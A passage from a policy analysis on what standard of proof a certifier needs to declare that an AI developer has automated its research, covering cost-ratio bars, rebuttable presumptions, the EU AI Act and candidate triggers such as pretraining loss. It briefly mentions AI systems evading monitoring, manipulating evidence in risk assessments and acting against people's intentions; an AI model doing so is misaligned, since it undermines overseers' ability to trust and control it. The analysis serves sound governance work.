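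US courts also use a middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for matters such as fraud or stripping someone of citizenship. The law does not fix a number for either of the two higher standards, so the percentages below are common readings.

| R (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm) | Bar | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Well below any standard for a verdict |
| 1.5 | 40% | Just below preponderance |
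| 1 | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 1/3 | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 1/9 | 90% | Beyond reasonable doubt, on a lenient reading |
| 1/19 | 95% | Beyond reasonable doubt, on a stricter reading |

Kaplan considered why judges never give jurors a numerical threshold for conviction, such as 99.5 percent certainty of guilt. One reason was that this would sound like permission to convict an innocent person once in every 200 cases. Kaplan also thought that in any rational system the number would vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

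A declaration about AI research is more like a ruling on compensation after an accident than a criminal conviction. A criminal court that is unsure can decline to punish anybody. After an accident, somebody has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the victim. Similarly, if a certifier makes no declaration, the public keeps whatever risk would have been reduced by the duties it triggers. A declaration also blames nobody. The main argument for criminal law's very high standard of proof therefore doesn't apply here.

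The bar need not be 50 percent. Courts use that figure in private disputes over money because they assume the two errors are equally bad. In 1979 the Supreme Court added that society has only "a minimal concern with the outcome" of such disputes. Society has a greater concern with the automation of AI research.

High stakes alone do not determine the required confidence either. As Kaplow points out, multiplying the costs of both errors by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Anyone arguing for a low bar therefore has to show that a missed crossing is worse than a false alarm, not just that AI is important.

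### Standards change behaviour

Kaplow has a deeper objection to deriving a bar in this way. Kaplan's formula takes the facts as fixed and sets a bar for sorting the guilty from the innocent, but a standard of proof also affects what people do before they reach court. A low standard deters harmful acts because wrongdoers expect to lose, but it also "chills" useful ones because innocent people fear losing too. For instance, doctors avoid risky patients, and companies avoid aggressive but lawful competition. Kaplow argues that the best standard balances deterrence against chilling, and that this balance depends on almost none of the factors behind the traditional rules.

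Kaplow shows that a stricter standard can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions. For example, people who no longer fear a wrongful verdict may do more things that are lawful but look suspicious, which gives courts more chances to err. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* models the choice of standard and finds that rules like those of the common law work best when the priority is to give people good incentives, while the higher standard of continental European courts does better when avoiding mistakes gets more weight.

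Kaplow considers the comparison with medical treatment fairly close when a rule regulates future conduct, and much looser when it works by influencing behaviour in advance. Declaring that an AI threshold has been crossed mainly regulates future conduct, since the resulting duties apply from then on. Unlike a tumour, however, a developer can respond to the criteria used to decide whether to intervene.

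Evidence gathering is the conduct that a low standard of proof is most likely to discourage. If weak evidence can trigger expensive duties, a developer can protect itself by running fewer internal studies, making its surveys vaguer and keeping out outside evaluators. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent's lawyers may later use the documents. If the standard is very high, a developer that never expects the evidence to meet it has little reason to prepare its safeguards early.

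This supports requiring developers to collect evidence more than it supports any particular standard of proof. A developer that must run the studies and keep the records, whatever they show, has much less opportunity to stay ignorant under a low standard. But a developer that wrote its own threshold can still respond by rewriting it.

### What each error costs here

The most obvious harm from a false positive is delay. The delay is long if the declaration halts development, as OpenAI's Critical level would, and short if it mainly requires better logs and assessments. A developer that slows down unnecessarily may also lose customers, staff and influence to its rivals. A false alarm also damages credibility, so governments and competitors may ignore the next declaration, which could be correct.

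These costs differ for the developer and for society as a whole. When a customer leaves one AI company for another, the first company loses the revenue but society loses very little, unless the rival is less careful. Much of the harm from a missed crossing, however, would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a false alarm costs a developer 10 units and everyone else nothing, while a missed crossing costs the developer 5 and everyone else 45. The developer's R is 0.5, which gives a bar of 67 percent. For society as a whole, R is 5 and the bar is 17 percent. At *p* = 0.4, a public body would declare a crossing, but an honest developer acting in its own interest would not, even with the same evidence.

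A false negative becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. If Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July, it would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress at the normal pace before it declared the crossing on 10 November. Cotra expects the pace to keep rising, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that is even roughly right, the last month of a missed crossing does far more harm than the first.

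Weak security during that time is a separate harm, because nobody can recall a stolen model. The least visible harm is lost time to respond. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, Anthropic's research arm warned that its current path could eventually leave humans unable to control AI systems, and argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause. Governments can hardly use that option well if developers know that progress has sped up and do not tell them.

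People who study these questions disagree most about how much harm would follow from a real crossing. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The survey asked them to estimate the chance of a more than threefold acceleration if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The question makes sense only if such an acceleration is not certain to follow. If shortages of computing power or slow experiments hold progress back, a missed crossing would do much less harm than Cotra's extrapolation implies.

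It is also unclear how much the duties would achieve. Logging could catch an insider or a misbehaving model, but it won't slow progress, so a certifier cannot attribute all the harm from runaway progress to a failure to start logging. The harm from losing competitive position is just as contested. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally depends on the assumptions that its rivals would not slow down too and that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer. A certifier who rejects either assumption will consider delay much less harmful.

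### Waiting for better evidence

The formula assumes that the certifier must decide now, but the certifier could also wait for another study. Waiting has value only if the study could change the decision. A certifier with R = 9 has a bar of 10 percent. If *p* is now 40 percent and the study could lower it to 18 percent at most, the certifier would declare whatever the study found and has no reason to wait.

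When a study could change the answer, much depends on whether the certifier can undo a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.4 and a study will settle the question in three months. A year of unnecessary duties costs 1 unit and a year of a missed crossing costs 3, and both costs build up evenly. If the certifier can cancel a mistaken declaration as soon as the study arrives, a false alarm costs 0.25 units and three months of a missed crossing cost 0.75. R is still 3 and the bar is still 25 percent, so the certifier should declare now.

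Next, add a loss of 0.5 units that the developer can't recover, such as an abandoned training run. A false alarm now costs 0.75 units, exactly as much as three months of a missed crossing. The bar rises to 50 percent, and at *p* = 0.4 the certifier should wait. In general, if S is the irrecoverable cost of declaring, *f* the cost of unnecessary duties during the wait and *h* the harm from a missed crossing over the same period, the bar for declaring now is

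(S + *f*) / (S + *f* + *h*)

and it increases with S.

A missed crossing can also do permanent damage. If three months without better security carried an expected loss of 1.5 units from stolen models, *h* would be 2.25 and the bar would fall back to 25 percent. Irreversibility therefore supports a higher bar only when the permanent losses from declaring are large relative to those from silence. An order to halt a big training run may well meet that condition, but an order to keep logs falls far short of it.

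The example also makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the study will give a clear answer. When the acceleration factor is as close to the threshold as METR's estimate, a clear answer requires far more data than anyone could gather in three months. By the time enough data existed, they would describe the developer as it was several model generations earlier.

### Who should set the bar

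If the required confidence depends on how bad each error is, someone has to make a value judgement, and it is not obvious that the person who measures the acceleration should make it. Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this problem since the 1950s.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

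Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He argued that they should report probabilities, which others can combine with their own values, because a scientist cannot know every use people will make of a result. His example was a batch of vaccine that might contain live polio virus. How confident we need to be that it is virus-free depends on whether we mean to give it to children or to animals, so no single verdict of "safe" could serve both purposes.

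Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4. His answer is weak if it means only that people can be wrong about probabilities. Heather Douglas gave a stronger one in 2000 by looking at the steps that come before any final number. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Douglas argued that since the evidence cannot settle how to classify these slides, scientists ought to consider the consequences of each mistake when they decide.

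Measuring AI acceleration involves many borderline judgments, such as how Anthropic handled the missing survey answer and which scale METR chose for task difficulty. Jeffrey's clean division of labour is not available when these choices can move *p* above or below the required confidence.

An evaluator can still report a probability and how much each debatable choice changes it, and leave the certifier to state and defend R. METR did part of this in November when it published the effect of changing the scale, but it didn't publish the probability of a crossing, and the redactions prevent outsiders from calculating a reliable one.

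Evaluators also give verdicts that assume a required level of confidence. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, but what counts as adequate depends on R. A certifier with R = 9 would need to know whether the probability was below 10 percent, and the survey in that report could not show this because its lowest answer was "<50%". At R = 1 the cutoff would be 50 percent, so that answer would at least have matched it. METR's verdict was fair by the standard of Anthropic's own claim, but a certifier still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

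An evaluator who follows scientific custom still assumes how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, without having to argue for it. Suppose the evaluator reports a crossing only when the whole of a 95 percent interval lies above the threshold. If we read the interval as a probability, this leaves at most a 2.5 percent chance that the true value is below the threshold, so the evaluator requires at least 97.5 percent confidence. That requirement is right only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that ratio when a reported crossing triggers only a duty to keep logs.

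When the developer both evaluates and certifies, as Anthropic does under its own policy, readers cannot tell whether the company declined to declare a crossing because it thought one unlikely or because it thought a false alarm costly. An outsider might accept the company's estimate of *p* and reject its R, but only if the company states the two separately.

### How much evidence AI policy should demand

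Researchers had a similar argument in 2024 and 2025 about AI regulation in general. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on the ground that regulation must be based on empirical evidence.

Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does for food), from "process" rules, which govern how developers go about it (as nutrition labeling does). They argue that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They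 list fifteen such measures, including model registration and both internal and independent risk assessments. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments in February 2025, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly required them.

The two camps have much in common under the cost formula. Bommasani and colleagues say that a highly committal policy needs a high bar, which follows from its large C(FP), and Casper and colleagues say that a reporting duty needs only a low bar, which follows from its small C(FP). By 2025 Bommasani and most of the same co-authors were themselves urging governments to use policy to speed up the production of evidence, and acknowledging that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The remaining dispute is mainly about which duties have a small C(FP).

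Casper and colleagues call the downside of a process rule such as registration "practically negligible". This is convincing for a form that a company files, but less so for a full outside review of a frontier developer, which could expose research secrets that help rivals go faster. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions. If the reason is sound, disclosure harms safety as well as the developer's business.

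They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are harder to measure than others, and systems can work well until they fail. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of those successes. Months of uneventful public use likewise don't prove that a model is safe. But biased evidence is a reason to correct *p*, and a certifier who also lowered the required confidence because of the bias would be counting it twice.

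Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for proof to delay regulation for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing ties to AI companies in the original article. The history of tobacco and fossil fuel regulation is a good reason to distrust a standard set by the party that has to meet it, but a company with a financial interest in delay may still be right that the evidence is thin.

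### Costs nobody can measure, and harms without limit

A natural objection is that nobody knows how much harm a missed crossing would do. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe concluded that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in the courtroom, and that using it would conflict with other important values even if it made trials more accurate. Similarly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of risks from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

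That criticism is weaker against *p*, which the certifier can estimate from years of measured progress, than against C(FN), which includes the chance of disasters that have never happened. But the certifier can decide without a figure for C(FN). At *p* = 0.4, it only has to judge whether a missed crossing is more or less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and people with very different estimates of the harm might agree on that. A certifier that names no ratio but waits until a crossing is more likely than not is implicitly using R = 1, even if it never considered costs.

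Using numbers still carries two dangers. First, costs that are easy to price, such as weeks of delay, tend to get more weight than costs that are not, such as governments' lost preparation time, and this pushes R down. Second, a certifier who picks R after seeing *p* can justify any decision it likes. The remedy is to publish R, or at least a range for it, before the evidence comes in. Setting R in advance also suits a threshold because the certifier will apply the same rule many times and should judge it by its overall results.

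Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the uncertainty. They might say that if automated AI research could end in catastrophe, C(FN) is so large that the certifier should declare on almost no evidence. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken declaration, then R = 10,000 and the required confidence is 0.01 percent, which hardly any developer could stay below.

This calculation assumes that every missed crossing leads to catastrophe and that a declaration would have prevented it. If the duties would instead have lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of a miss is 10 units and the bar is about 9 percent. A false alarm might also raise the chance of the same catastrophe, for example by giving a careless rival the lead. If it raised that chance by 1 in 5,000, it would cost 3 units instead of 1, and the bar would rise to 23 percent. All these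 numbers are invented, but they show that the bar can stay high enough for evidence to matter even when the possible harm is extreme.

METR's finding that catastrophic risk from the July models was low supports using a small probability for now. That probability will presumably grow as models become more capable, so the same duties could justify a lower bar next year. Anyone convinced that R is already in the thousands has a good argument for imposing the duties on every large developer now. They don't need a certifier, because a declaration made at a bar of 0.01 percent would not show whether a crossing had happened.

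## Presumptions that shift the burden of proof to developers

Even with a defined standard of proof, an outside certifier that has to prove a threshold has been crossed can fail simply because the developer hands over very little evidence. A rebuttable presumption lets the certifier prove an easier fact instead, after which the threshold is treated as crossed unless the developer shows otherwise.

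### How a presumption works

Suppose a law presumes that a developer has crossed the threshold once an auditor finds that it spends more on running AI systems for its own research than on its researchers' pay. The developer then has 60 days to send evidence that it has not crossed the threshold, and a public agency decides whether the evidence is good enough. Until the agency decides, the developer must keep full logs and admit outside evaluators, but it does not have to stop any training run.

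Each step needs its own rule. If the law doesn't say who judges the rebuttal, a developer can end the matter just by filing one. If it doesn't say whether the presumption applies while the rebuttal is under review, whichever side benefits from delay has a reason to cause it.

### Producing evidence and persuading

A presumption can shift the burden of production alone or the burden of persuasion as well. In US civil cases, *Rules of Evidence Rule 301* shifts only the burden of production by default. The party facing the presumption must produce evidence against it, but the other side still has to convince the court. *§ 5.05 FEDERAL RULE 301* explains that this evidence must be enough for a reasonable jury to find the presumed fact false. The presumption then disappears, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory.

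Congress chose this version over two others. An advisory committee had proposed making the opposing party disprove the presumed fact. The House of Representatives thought that gave presumptions too much force, and wanted juries to weigh a presumption as if it were evidence. The Senate's committee replied that California had tried something similar and repealed it after 93 "troublesome years". Congress can still write a presumption that shifts the burden of proof into a particular statute, and some states recognise both kinds. The Hawaii rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Rule 302 Presumptions in civil proceedings* provides for presumptions that shift the burden of producing evidence and others that shift the burden of proof.

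An AI developer could defeat the weaker kind of presumption with one respectable internal study. The certifier would then have to prove that the threshold had been crossed, although it would at least have the study. Under the stronger kind, the developer would have to convince the certifier that the threshold had not been crossed.

How much shifting the burden matters depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is *s* and the certifier bears the burden, it can declare a crossing only when the probability *p* that the threshold has been crossed is above *s*. If the developer bears the burden, the presumption of a crossing stands unless *p* is below 1 − *s*.

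| Standard | Certifier must show *p* above | Developer must show *p* below | Range in which the burden decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | An exact tie |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 25–75% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 5–95% |

If the probability that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is 0.37, as in the illustration, the company would win under a 50 percent standard whichever side bore the burden of proof. Under a 75 percent standard, it would win if the certifier had to prove the crossing but lose if the company had to disprove it, because the probability of no crossing is only 0.63.

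Requiring developers to disprove a crossing with confidence *s* is equivalent to declaring a crossing whenever its probability exceeds 1 − *s*. A law that set *s* at 75 percent would therefore treat any probability above 25 percent as a crossing, which suits someone who thinks a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm.

### The EU's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act already contains a presumption of the stronger kind. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Act classes such models as posing systemic risk, so their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

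Under *Article 52* (AI Act Service Desk, text as of 27 July 2026), a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the trigger or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission rejects the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider was "not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk.

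The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of supplying evidence on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A study that would be enough to remove a presumption under Rule 301 could easily fail this test. The evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. Safeguards do not count, because a model with good safeguards can still have dangerous capabilities. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

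The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, so the provider gains nothing by delaying. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

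A model below 10²⁵ operations can still come under the same rules. The Commission may designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but must first find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act therefore shifts the burden of proof to the provider only when a model reaches the compute threshold, which is easy to measure.

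The Act would need changes before it could deal with research automation. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the model that most speeds up a company's research may be one it never sells. The guidelines partly address this by treating a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but they do not clearly cover models that stay in-house. The trigger also measures the size of a training run, which is weak evidence of whether AI or people did the research behind it.

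The Commission may also lack the staff to judge rebuttals. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. If each case needed as many people as METR's assessment of Anthropic, the unit could handle about 14 at once, and only if its staff did nothing else.

### Benzene and new drugs

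US law has examples of both extremes. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had established a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as feasible. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the benzene case).

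Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. Congress had made industry prove safety in some other laws about toxic substances, but not in this one. Stevens did not require certainty and let the agency use cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

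An AI regulator could easily run into the same problem. If it requires developers to prove that the threshold has not been crossed, without clear authority from the legislature to do so, a court may put the burden back on the regulator. Nine years is also far too long to decide whether progress has doubled in the past year.

US drug law puts the burden of proof on the maker. A company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it cannot sell the drug if its evidence is inconclusive. A 1938 law already required makers to supply safety evidence, but an application took effect automatically if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set period. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress changed this default by requiring the agency's approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the agency does not act.

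Drug approval is an imperfect model for AI research. A drug maker can run a controlled trial on a product that stays the same, while an AI developer has to explain a trend across changing models. The law can also stop a drug at the point of sale, but AI research is automated inside the company before there is anything to sell. Anthropic comes closest to the drug model in its recommendations for the whole industry, which call for developers past the threshold to make a "strong argument" that, for instance, even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. But that argument is about safety after the threshold has been crossed, so it does not help anyone decide whether it has been.

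Three prominent US measures from 2025 use computing power to define which developers have duties, but none presumes from it that a developer has automated its research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced to require government testing before deployment, would use the same threshold. A developer can dispute how much computing it used, but it cannot escape the definition by showing that its model is harmless. SB 53 does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which produces some of the evidence that a presumption would need.

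Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, as enacted, includes a presumption that favours developers. If a developer met the law's requirements, a court must presume that it used reasonable care, and whoever sues has to show otherwise.

### Choosing a trigger fact

The fact that triggers a presumption has to be a good enough sign of the fact presumed. The committee notes to Rule 301 describe two railway cases on this point. In a 1910 case about a derailment, the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a train injured someone. In a 1929 case about a collision at a level crossing, it rejected a similar Georgia presumption because it found no rational connection between such a collision and anyone's negligence. According to the notes, the two decisions are hard to reconcile, and civil courts have since become more permissive. Still, the cases illustrate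 the idea well, because a derailment usually means somebody was careless, while a driver can easily cause a collision at a crossing.

Bayes' rule makes the idea exact:

odds after the trigger = odds before × (share of crossed developers that show it / share of uncrossed developers that show it)

A trigger that nearly every developer shows, crossed or not, barely changes the odds.

The share of a developer's code that AI writes is a flawed measure of research automation. It might reach 90 percent while people still limit the developer's pace by choosing experiments and interpreting results. It also stops being informative as it nears 100 percent. The share depends on definitions too, so a company could lower it by not counting autocompleted lines or code that a person later edited.

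Internal spending on AI is easier to audit, because auditors can check computing logs and invoices. But it measures how much AI a company uses rather than what the AI achieves, and as prices fall, the same budget buys more work each year. The trigger should exclude spending on monitoring, so that a developer does not move closer to a presumed crossing by monitoring its systems more carefully.

Benchmark trends come closest to measuring what a speed-up threshold is meant to detect. A law could require a comparison of the recent slope of a developer's scores with the slope over a fixed earlier period. It would have to specify the benchmarks, scale and base period in advance, because METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the scale. Developers would also have to submit models soon after staff start using them, or the trend would cover only publicly available models.

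### Pretraining loss as a trigger

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

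loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A legislature could use such a limit as a trigger fact. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

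Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and a trigger based on loss would also have applied to GPT-4.5 first.

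Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a measure based on loss misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a developer's models could improve at about half the usual pace with no change in loss.

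Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number at almost no cost, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the model gave zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could probably still do excellent research. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless find perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and would include it among other limits.

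The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This objection is weaker against a trigger than against a limit, because a developer that trips a trigger has to explain itself but can go on training, so it has less reason to change its methods. Pachocki acknowledged that comparing loss between companies is difficult. A trigger avoids most of that difficulty because it could compare a developer's loss only with its own past loss.

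A sudden fall in loss is also a poor trigger on its own because it shows that training has improved, but not whether AI or people found the improvement. It could support a presumption alongside evidence of heavy AI use. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The certifier is trying to determine the last of these, so it cannot be the trigger.

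### A possible rule

The table compares some triggers for a developer that, before any check, has a 20 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. The shares are invented, and the combined rows assume that spending and benchmark trends are independent among developers that have crossed and among those that have not.

| Trigger | Crossed developers that show it | Uncrossed developers that show it | Chance of a crossing once shown |
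|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes at least 80% of code | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| AI research spending exceeds researchers' pay | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| Benchmark slope at least 1.5 times the old one | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Either spending or slope | 98% | 60% | 29% |
| Both spending and slope | 72% | 10% | 64% |

Requiring both facts makes the presumption much more reliable, but it misses 28 percent of crossings. Accepting either fact misses almost none, but it also wrongly flags most developers that have not crossed the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) takes the second approach in a scheme for controlling access to AI systems, placing each system in the highest tier that any indicator suggests.

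A law could use different triggers for different duties. Either fact could trigger logging and outside access, since a false alarm there would do little harm, while both together could trigger more expensive duties, such as stronger security. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

The developer would report a trigger within two weeks, as in the EU, and the cheap duties would start at once. The developer would then have a fixed time to rebut the presumption. The certifier would also need a deadline, and the law would have to state what happens if the certifier misses it. Letting the presumption lapse would repeat the weakness of the 1938 drug law. Keeping all the duties in force indefinitely would let an understaffed certifier impose the expensive ones without ever judging the evidence. A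 reasonable compromise is to keep only the cheap duties in force until the certifier decides.

### What should rebut the presumption

A developer could show that the trigger was misleading. If it had tuned its models to the benchmarks, for example, they should show a smaller gain on tests it had never seen. It could also accept that progress had doubled but show that automation was not a substantial cause. Dated records of experiment computing, hiring and changes in training methods would bear on this. A better test would be to randomly assign some teams to work without the developer's newest models for a few weeks and compare what the teams achieved. A developer can assign its own staff, so refusals to take part should be less of a problem than they were for METR, which relied on volunteers. Such a trial would miss gains that spread between teams, and it would take up research time.

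Safeguards should not count as a rebuttal, for the reason the EU guidelines give. If the developer has to show that the probability is below 25 percent, a staff survey whose lowest option is "<50%" should not count either. Certifiers should also be careful with analyses that AI systems helped to write. Anthropic warns that at this threshold AI may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that case.

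Courts have long drawn conclusions against parties that withhold evidence, which lawyers call adverse inferences. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith did not produce the stones, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

Economists have a theory of why a presumption against developers who withhold evidence works. If a party can prove good news without difficulty or harm to itself, silence suggests that the news is bad, so everyone except those with the worst news has a reason to disclose. The argument is weaker when disclosure is difficult or harmful. Suppose there is a 0.37 chance that a developer has crossed the threshold. If developers that have crossed it withhold a certain record twice as often as those that haven't,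 withholding raises the chance to 0.54. If both groups withhold the record equally often because rivals could use it, the chance stays at 0.37.

A developer's fear of helping rivals is therefore only a partial defence. Details of a large advance in AI research would help rivals more than details of a small one, so even an entirely honest developer may have more reason to keep secrets if it has crossed the threshold.

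Withholding evidence from the public should be treated separately from withholding it from the certifier. METR saw much of the evidence that Anthropic had it redact, so it would make little sense for METR to draw an adverse inference against Anthropic on those points. A public certifier could avoid much of the conflict by giving developers a secure way to share secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) shows how this might work. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outside experts who help must keep what they learn confidential.

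If a developer refuses to share records even after the certifier has offered to protect them, the certifier should draw an adverse inference, but only about what those records could have shown. A developer that withheld its computing accounts, for instance, could no longer argue that extra computing explained the acceleration, but its refusal would not prove that models can replace researchers.

US federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. That test would be too lenient for an AI developer that chose never to create the records. A legal duty to keep such records would solve this, because the developer would then be at fault for not having them.

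### Arguments for and against shifting the burden

The main argument for shifting the burden is that developers can get the evidence far more easily than anyone else, because they have the logs, the unreleased models and the staff who understand both. Developers also have little reason to study a question when they gain from leaving it unresolved. If they stood to lose instead, they would want good evidence before anyone asked for it.

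To rebut the presumption, a developer would have to support only a limited claim, such as that its acceleration factor is below 2, and it can often do so with measurements. With the margin of error used earlier for METR's estimate, a developer could show this with 75 percent confidence if its measured factor was about 1.8 or less, and with 95 percent confidence if it was about 1.54 or less. The objection that this asks developers to prove a negative is stronger for those close to the threshold, and stronger still when the choice of scale can move the estimate more than the statistical error does. These developers would find the presumption almost impossible to rebut at a 95 percent standard, which is a good reason not to set the standard that high.

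A bigger problem is that triggers become outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that bigger pretraining runs produce better models, just as companies were turning to other methods. The EU's trigger dates from 2023. France and Germany wanted to raise it, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April it had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens more models were likely to pass the trigger within months. The July text still set the trigger at 10²⁵.

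The Act already obliges the Commission to update the trigger when necessary, so a duty to update is evidently not enough. An expiry date would put more pressure on the regulator, but if the regulator did nothing, the presumption would lapse just when AI was advancing fastest. A safer rule would still require developers to report after the trigger expired, but would no longer shift the burden of persuasion to them.

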